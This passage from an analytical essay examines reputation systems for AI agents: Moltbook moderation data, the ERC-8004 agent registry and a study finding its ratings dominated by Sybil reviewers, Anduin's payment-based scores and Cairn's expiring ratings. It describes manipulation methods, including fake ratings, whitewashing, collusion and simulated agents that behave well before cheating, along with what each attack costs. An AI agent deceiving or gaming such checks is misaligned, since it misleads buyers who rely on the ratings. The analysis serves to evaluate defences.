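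Agents do seem to react to hostile text as they read it. Feng and colleagues found conflict in 25.9% of the replies to hostile early comments, compared with 11.1% of the replies to other early comments. Some subjects provoke more conflict than others, so the hostile comments may not have caused the difference. Even if they did, they affected agents that were reading the thread at the time, which is much easier than changing how an agent behaves a week later.

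The volume of minting fell after Moltbook changed its instructions on 14 February to forbid cryptocurrency promotion in its main submolt. Such posts there dropped by 83%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues credit to the new rule. However, the share of such posts in the submolt only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, because all other posts fell by about 79%. Most of the drop was therefore part of a general decline, and by early March the share was back above 50%.

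Direct intervention by Moltbook had a more lasting effect on the four coordinated accounts that Li identified. Their share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% afterward. The platform's sanction didn't depend on whether the accounts' owners cared what other agents thought of them.

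## Reputation registries and markets for AI agents

Agents on Moltbook had little to lose from a downvote, but an agent that sells a service can lose buyers over a bad rating. Developers have started to build reputation systems for this kind of trade, and some of these systems already hold records of real ratings and payments.

### Choosing better agents or changing them

Suppose a market has two sellers, one that does 90% of its jobs well and one that does 50% well. If they split the jobs equally, 70% of all jobs are done well. If ratings then raise the better seller's share to four-fifths, 82% are done well, although neither seller has changed.

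Buyers benefit from this selection, but it differs from the weaker seller raising its own rate to 70% to win back customers. Only the second case shows an agent responding to an implicit reward. The average quality of purchases can rise in both cases, so researchers would have to follow the same sellers on comparable jobs and compare them with sellers whose ratings buyers can't see. Even then, an owner can replace the model behind a seller's identity, so the seller's work can improve without any agent having learned.

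### The rules of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording the identities and ratings of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. One of its three registries, the identity registry, gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. Anyone can register an agent for a transaction fee, which makes it cheap to whitewash a bad record by registering again. Owners can also sell the token, so someone could buy a good record to exploit it.

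The reputation registry stores feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks, each recorded as a result from 0 to 100. For example, a checker might repeat the agent's work with their own money at stake. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working validation registry on the main networks by mid-May.

The rules on who can submit ratings loosened over time. The table compares the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) with a later draft published by Ethereum and with the program that Xiong and colleagues studied.

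| Version | Who can rate an agent | What a rating records |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Registered agents that it has authorised | An optional number and details, stored outside the blockchain |
| Later draft | Anyone it has authorised | A score from 0 to 100, with optional labels and a link to details |
| Deployed program | Anyone except its owner and approved operators | Almost any number, positive or negative, with optional labels and a link |

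In both drafts, the agent authorises a client to leave feedback when it accepts the job, before either side knows how the job will go. An owner could still authorise its own fake customers, and the later draft states that Sybil attacks remain possible. Authorisation did keep out strangers who wanted to slander an agent, but the deployed program lets them leave feedback too.

Raters can use the same numeric field to record the percentage of time an agent was online, a star rating, a response time in milliseconds or revenue in dollars, so an average across all of an agent's feedback may be meaningless. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives the example of an agent that was online 99.77% of the time, recorded as 9977 with two decimal places.

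The average rating is also easy to manipulate. If ten ratings average 80, a single rating of 190 raises the average to 90. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Quicknode, whose website displays the ratings, prevents this by counting only values from 0 to 100. Even with that limit, the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to pass an average of 90, which costs about a quarter of a cent to submit on the cheapest of the three blockchains studied.

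The standard recommends that users choose whose ratings to count instead of taking the plain average, and it leaves it to separate services to judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues say these services don't exist yet.

According to Singh (2026), in a guide for the blockchain company Alchemy, people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard. MetaMask makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and Coinbase developed x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web requests. Both stand to gain if agents trade on blockchains, even if the ratings are poor.

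### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They released the study in June and have since revised it.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
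| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, then, most rated agents had no reputation apart from what flagged reviewers had given them.

Some agents also had ratings from other reviewers. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised these agents' scores by a median of 11 points, and by 16 points for those with a working registration and a listed service, the ones a buyer might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9 points.

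That could be slander, but the largest group on BNB Smart Chain suggests that automated scoring could also explain it. The group's 20 wallets submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of the group's scores were exactly 70. A script that gives nearly every agent 70 will lower the average of any agent that others rate at 90, even if nobody means to harm it.

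### How reliable are the Sybil flags?

A new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet. If several wallets had the same first funder, the researchers treated their reviewers as one coordinated group.

A shared funder is weaker evidence than a shared owner. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from the same exchange wallet, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its users. The study excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but it doesn't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets. It also doesn't report a false positive rate.

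The study's data give some reason to worry that the method flagged genuine ratings. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs mean little, because a rater can make one up. But they also traced 669 of the proofs to real payments, so the method must have flagged more than 600 ratings that cite a real payment. All but one of the 669 payments went through the same escrow service. Perhaps one operator paid its own agents to make its ratings look genuine, or the method may have flagged ratings from that service's real customers.

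The method can also miss Sybils. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then stopped. Because the main flag ignores smart contracts, Xiong and colleagues found this group only through a separate check.

Other evidence against the ratings doesn't depend on the flags. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without proof of payment or a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers made no payments of the type x402 uses during the study, though some may have rated free services or paid in other ways. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were uncorrelated, but nearly all the BNB Smart Chain scores were above 90, which leaves little variation to compare. I'd treat the exact Sybil percentages as uncertain, but the ratings show very little sign of honest customer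 feedback.

The study doesn't measure whether ratings changed what agents did, and leaves the ratings' effects on buyers and sellers to later work. Its closest evidence is a count of replies to reviews. Owners of 8.5% of the agents on Base had answered a review, and almost none had on the other two blockchains, but a reply doesn't show that service improved. Agents also had little income to protect. Among agents on Base whose payments the study could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents.

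Three of the study's authors had earlier written a survey with Davide Crapis, one of the standard's authors, and they revised the study after hearing from the standard's team. These connections probably didn't soften the findings much, since the study is still very critical of the registry.

### Anduin: ratings from payments

Anduin avoids the problem of false reviews by using payments instead of reviews. It applies the max-flow method to the payments that link a buyer to a new seller.

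Suppose a buyer has paid supplier P $4 and is considering a new seller, N. Two of P's other customers, X and Y, have paid N. Each payment is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid.

| Pipe | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Buyer to P | 4 |
| P to X | 8 |
| X to N | 8 |
| P to Y | 1 |
| Y to N | 1 |

The pipes through X and Y could carry 9 in total, but only 4 can get from the buyer to P. The maximum flow from the buyer to N, which is N's score, is therefore 4.

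Now suppose that N is a fraud and that X and Y are fake customers under its control. They can make their pipes to N as large as they like, because N's owner gets the money back, but P keeps whatever they pay it. If they pay P only one cent between them, no more than one cent can flow to N. To give N a score of 4, they have to pay P $4.

The plain version produces many ties because a buyer's own spending limits every seller's score, so Ramji and colleagues tried two variants. The first gives X and Y separate copies of the buyer's pipe, so N scores 4 + 1 = 5. The second, called amplified, doubles the buyer's pipe because two fellow customers have paid N, and lets them share it, so N scores 8. In all three versions, an attacker's score can't exceed what it pays to the buyer's existing suppliers.

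Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 157 days of x402 payments, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. They calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June, then checked whether each buyer's next new supplier was at the top of that buyer's list, which had 381 candidates on average. They also calculated the lowest cost of putting a fraudulent seller at the top of every buyer's list, or among the top 25.

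| Sellers ranked by | Next supplier ranked first | Cost of top place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, plain | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate copies | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

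The amplified version predicts purchases about as well as counting shared customers does, but taking first place costs an attacker 23 times as much, and reaching the top 25 only 11 times as much. Attacking a single large target is also fairly cheap. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291. These figures also exclude the value of whatever P delivers to the fake customers for their money.

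The accuracy test covers very few buyers. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90 days, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and 813 of these bought from an established supplier that was new to them. Sellers have little reason to protect a relationship when 97% of buyers don't come back within a month, although new buyers could still give them a reason.

A deeper problem is that a payment shows that somebody bought something, but not that they were satisfied. If N takes money from real customers of P and sends them junk, their payments raise its score just as satisfied customers' payments would. Repeat business would be a better sign of quality, but about half of the buyer–seller pairs had only one payment between them. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the separate days on which a buyer paid a seller. This method predicted best of all, ranking 25.5% of next suppliers first. They left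 it out of the main attack tests because faking it takes time as well as money, and they couldn't express the waiting in dollars.

The test therefore shows that Anduin predicts which sellers buyers will pay, not that it helps them find better ones. It also can't show whether the ratings change sellers' conduct, because Ramji and colleagues calculated them afterwards from old payments. Anduin comes from the research group of Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Because Anduin bases reputation on payments, it gives sellers a reason to want more payments.

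### Cairn: ratings that expire

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. Their system, Cairn, collects explicit ratings of data sources, software tools and other agents, and asks raters to explain them. Each rating has a score s from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight w, normally 1 if the rater used the service and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. Raters can also describe the task and what went wrong. A small language model can rate a tool automatically after an agent uses it, to make rating nearly effortless.

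Cairn keeps two running totals for each service, α for good evidence and β for bad. Both start at 1. When a rating arrives t days after the last one, they become

new α = 1 + (old α − 1) × 2^(−t/3) + ws

new β = 1 + (old β − 1) × 2^(−t/3) + w(1 − s)

so evidence loses half its influence every three days. This is called a Beta model, after the probability distribution that the two totals describe. The estimated quality is α/(α + β). Cairn then moves this estimate towards a neutral 0.5, depending on how much evidence n = α + β − 2 there is:

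score = c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n/(n + 3).

One slanderer can't do much damage to a new service's score. Suppose the service gets a rating of 0 with full weight. Then α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, for an estimated quality of 1/3. With n = 1, c is 1/4, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.458. If a second rating of 0 arrives three days later, β is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the score falls to 0.429.

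The rapid expiry lets a service that has improved recover quickly, but it also helps cheats. After a month without new ratings, a hundred bad ones together count for only a tenth of one rating, and the score is back to almost exactly 0.5. An agent can get the benefits of whitewashing just by waiting, without changing its name. Honest agents lose a good record just as quickly if nobody hires them.

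Chard and colleagues tested the system in simulations where agents hired and rated one another. (They used 5 instead of 3 in the formula for c, so scores moved more slowly.)

| Type of agent | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | Always gave wrong answers, but rated honestly | Depended on how agents chose whom to hire |
| Slanderer | Gave wrong answers and rated everyone 0 | Little harm while slanderers were a minority; near half, honest agents looked bad too |
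| Colluder | Gave correct answers and good ratings only to its own group | Detected only while colluders were a minority |
| Camouflaged agent | Answered correctly at first, then always wrongly | Detected in 95% of cases during the run |

Cairn identified the liars perfectly when agents hired at random. Detection almost completely failed when agents hired only those with a good enough score, because liars without customers got no new ratings and their old ones expired. These results measure how accurately Cairn labelled the liars, not how much damage they did, so refusing to hire them may still have protected buyers.

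The need for an honest majority is a much more serious weakness. Xiong and colleagues flagged 91% of the reviewer wallets on Base. If most of those flags are right, a system like Cairn would fail there unless it could limit each person to one identity. Cairn requires an access key to submit ratings, but Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. The 95% result for camouflage is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent can gain from cheating on one large order even if others find out afterwards.

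In Cairn's real-world test, a language model rated three comments by each of 5,000 very active agents on Moltbook. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' karma (0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents with low ratings and 116 for those with high ratings. A second language model's ratings correlated strongly with the first's (0.85), but the two models may share the same biases. If the ratings are accurate, a buyer could choose better agents by using them than by using karma.

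The paper doesn't measure whether being rated makes agents better. The simulated agents followed fixed scripts, so they couldn't improve, and Chard and colleagues didn't track the Moltbook agents after rating them. Like Circle, they were testing their own system, though their commercial interests are less obvious because they work at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

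An experiment could test whether public ratings change how agents behave, apart from helping buyers choose better agents. Researchers could publish the ratings of a randomly chosen half of the agents in a market, tell every agent whether its ratings were public, and later send all of them the same anonymous test jobs. Every agent would get these jobs however many customers it had gained or lost, so if the agents with public ratings did better work, buyers' choices couldn't be the reason.
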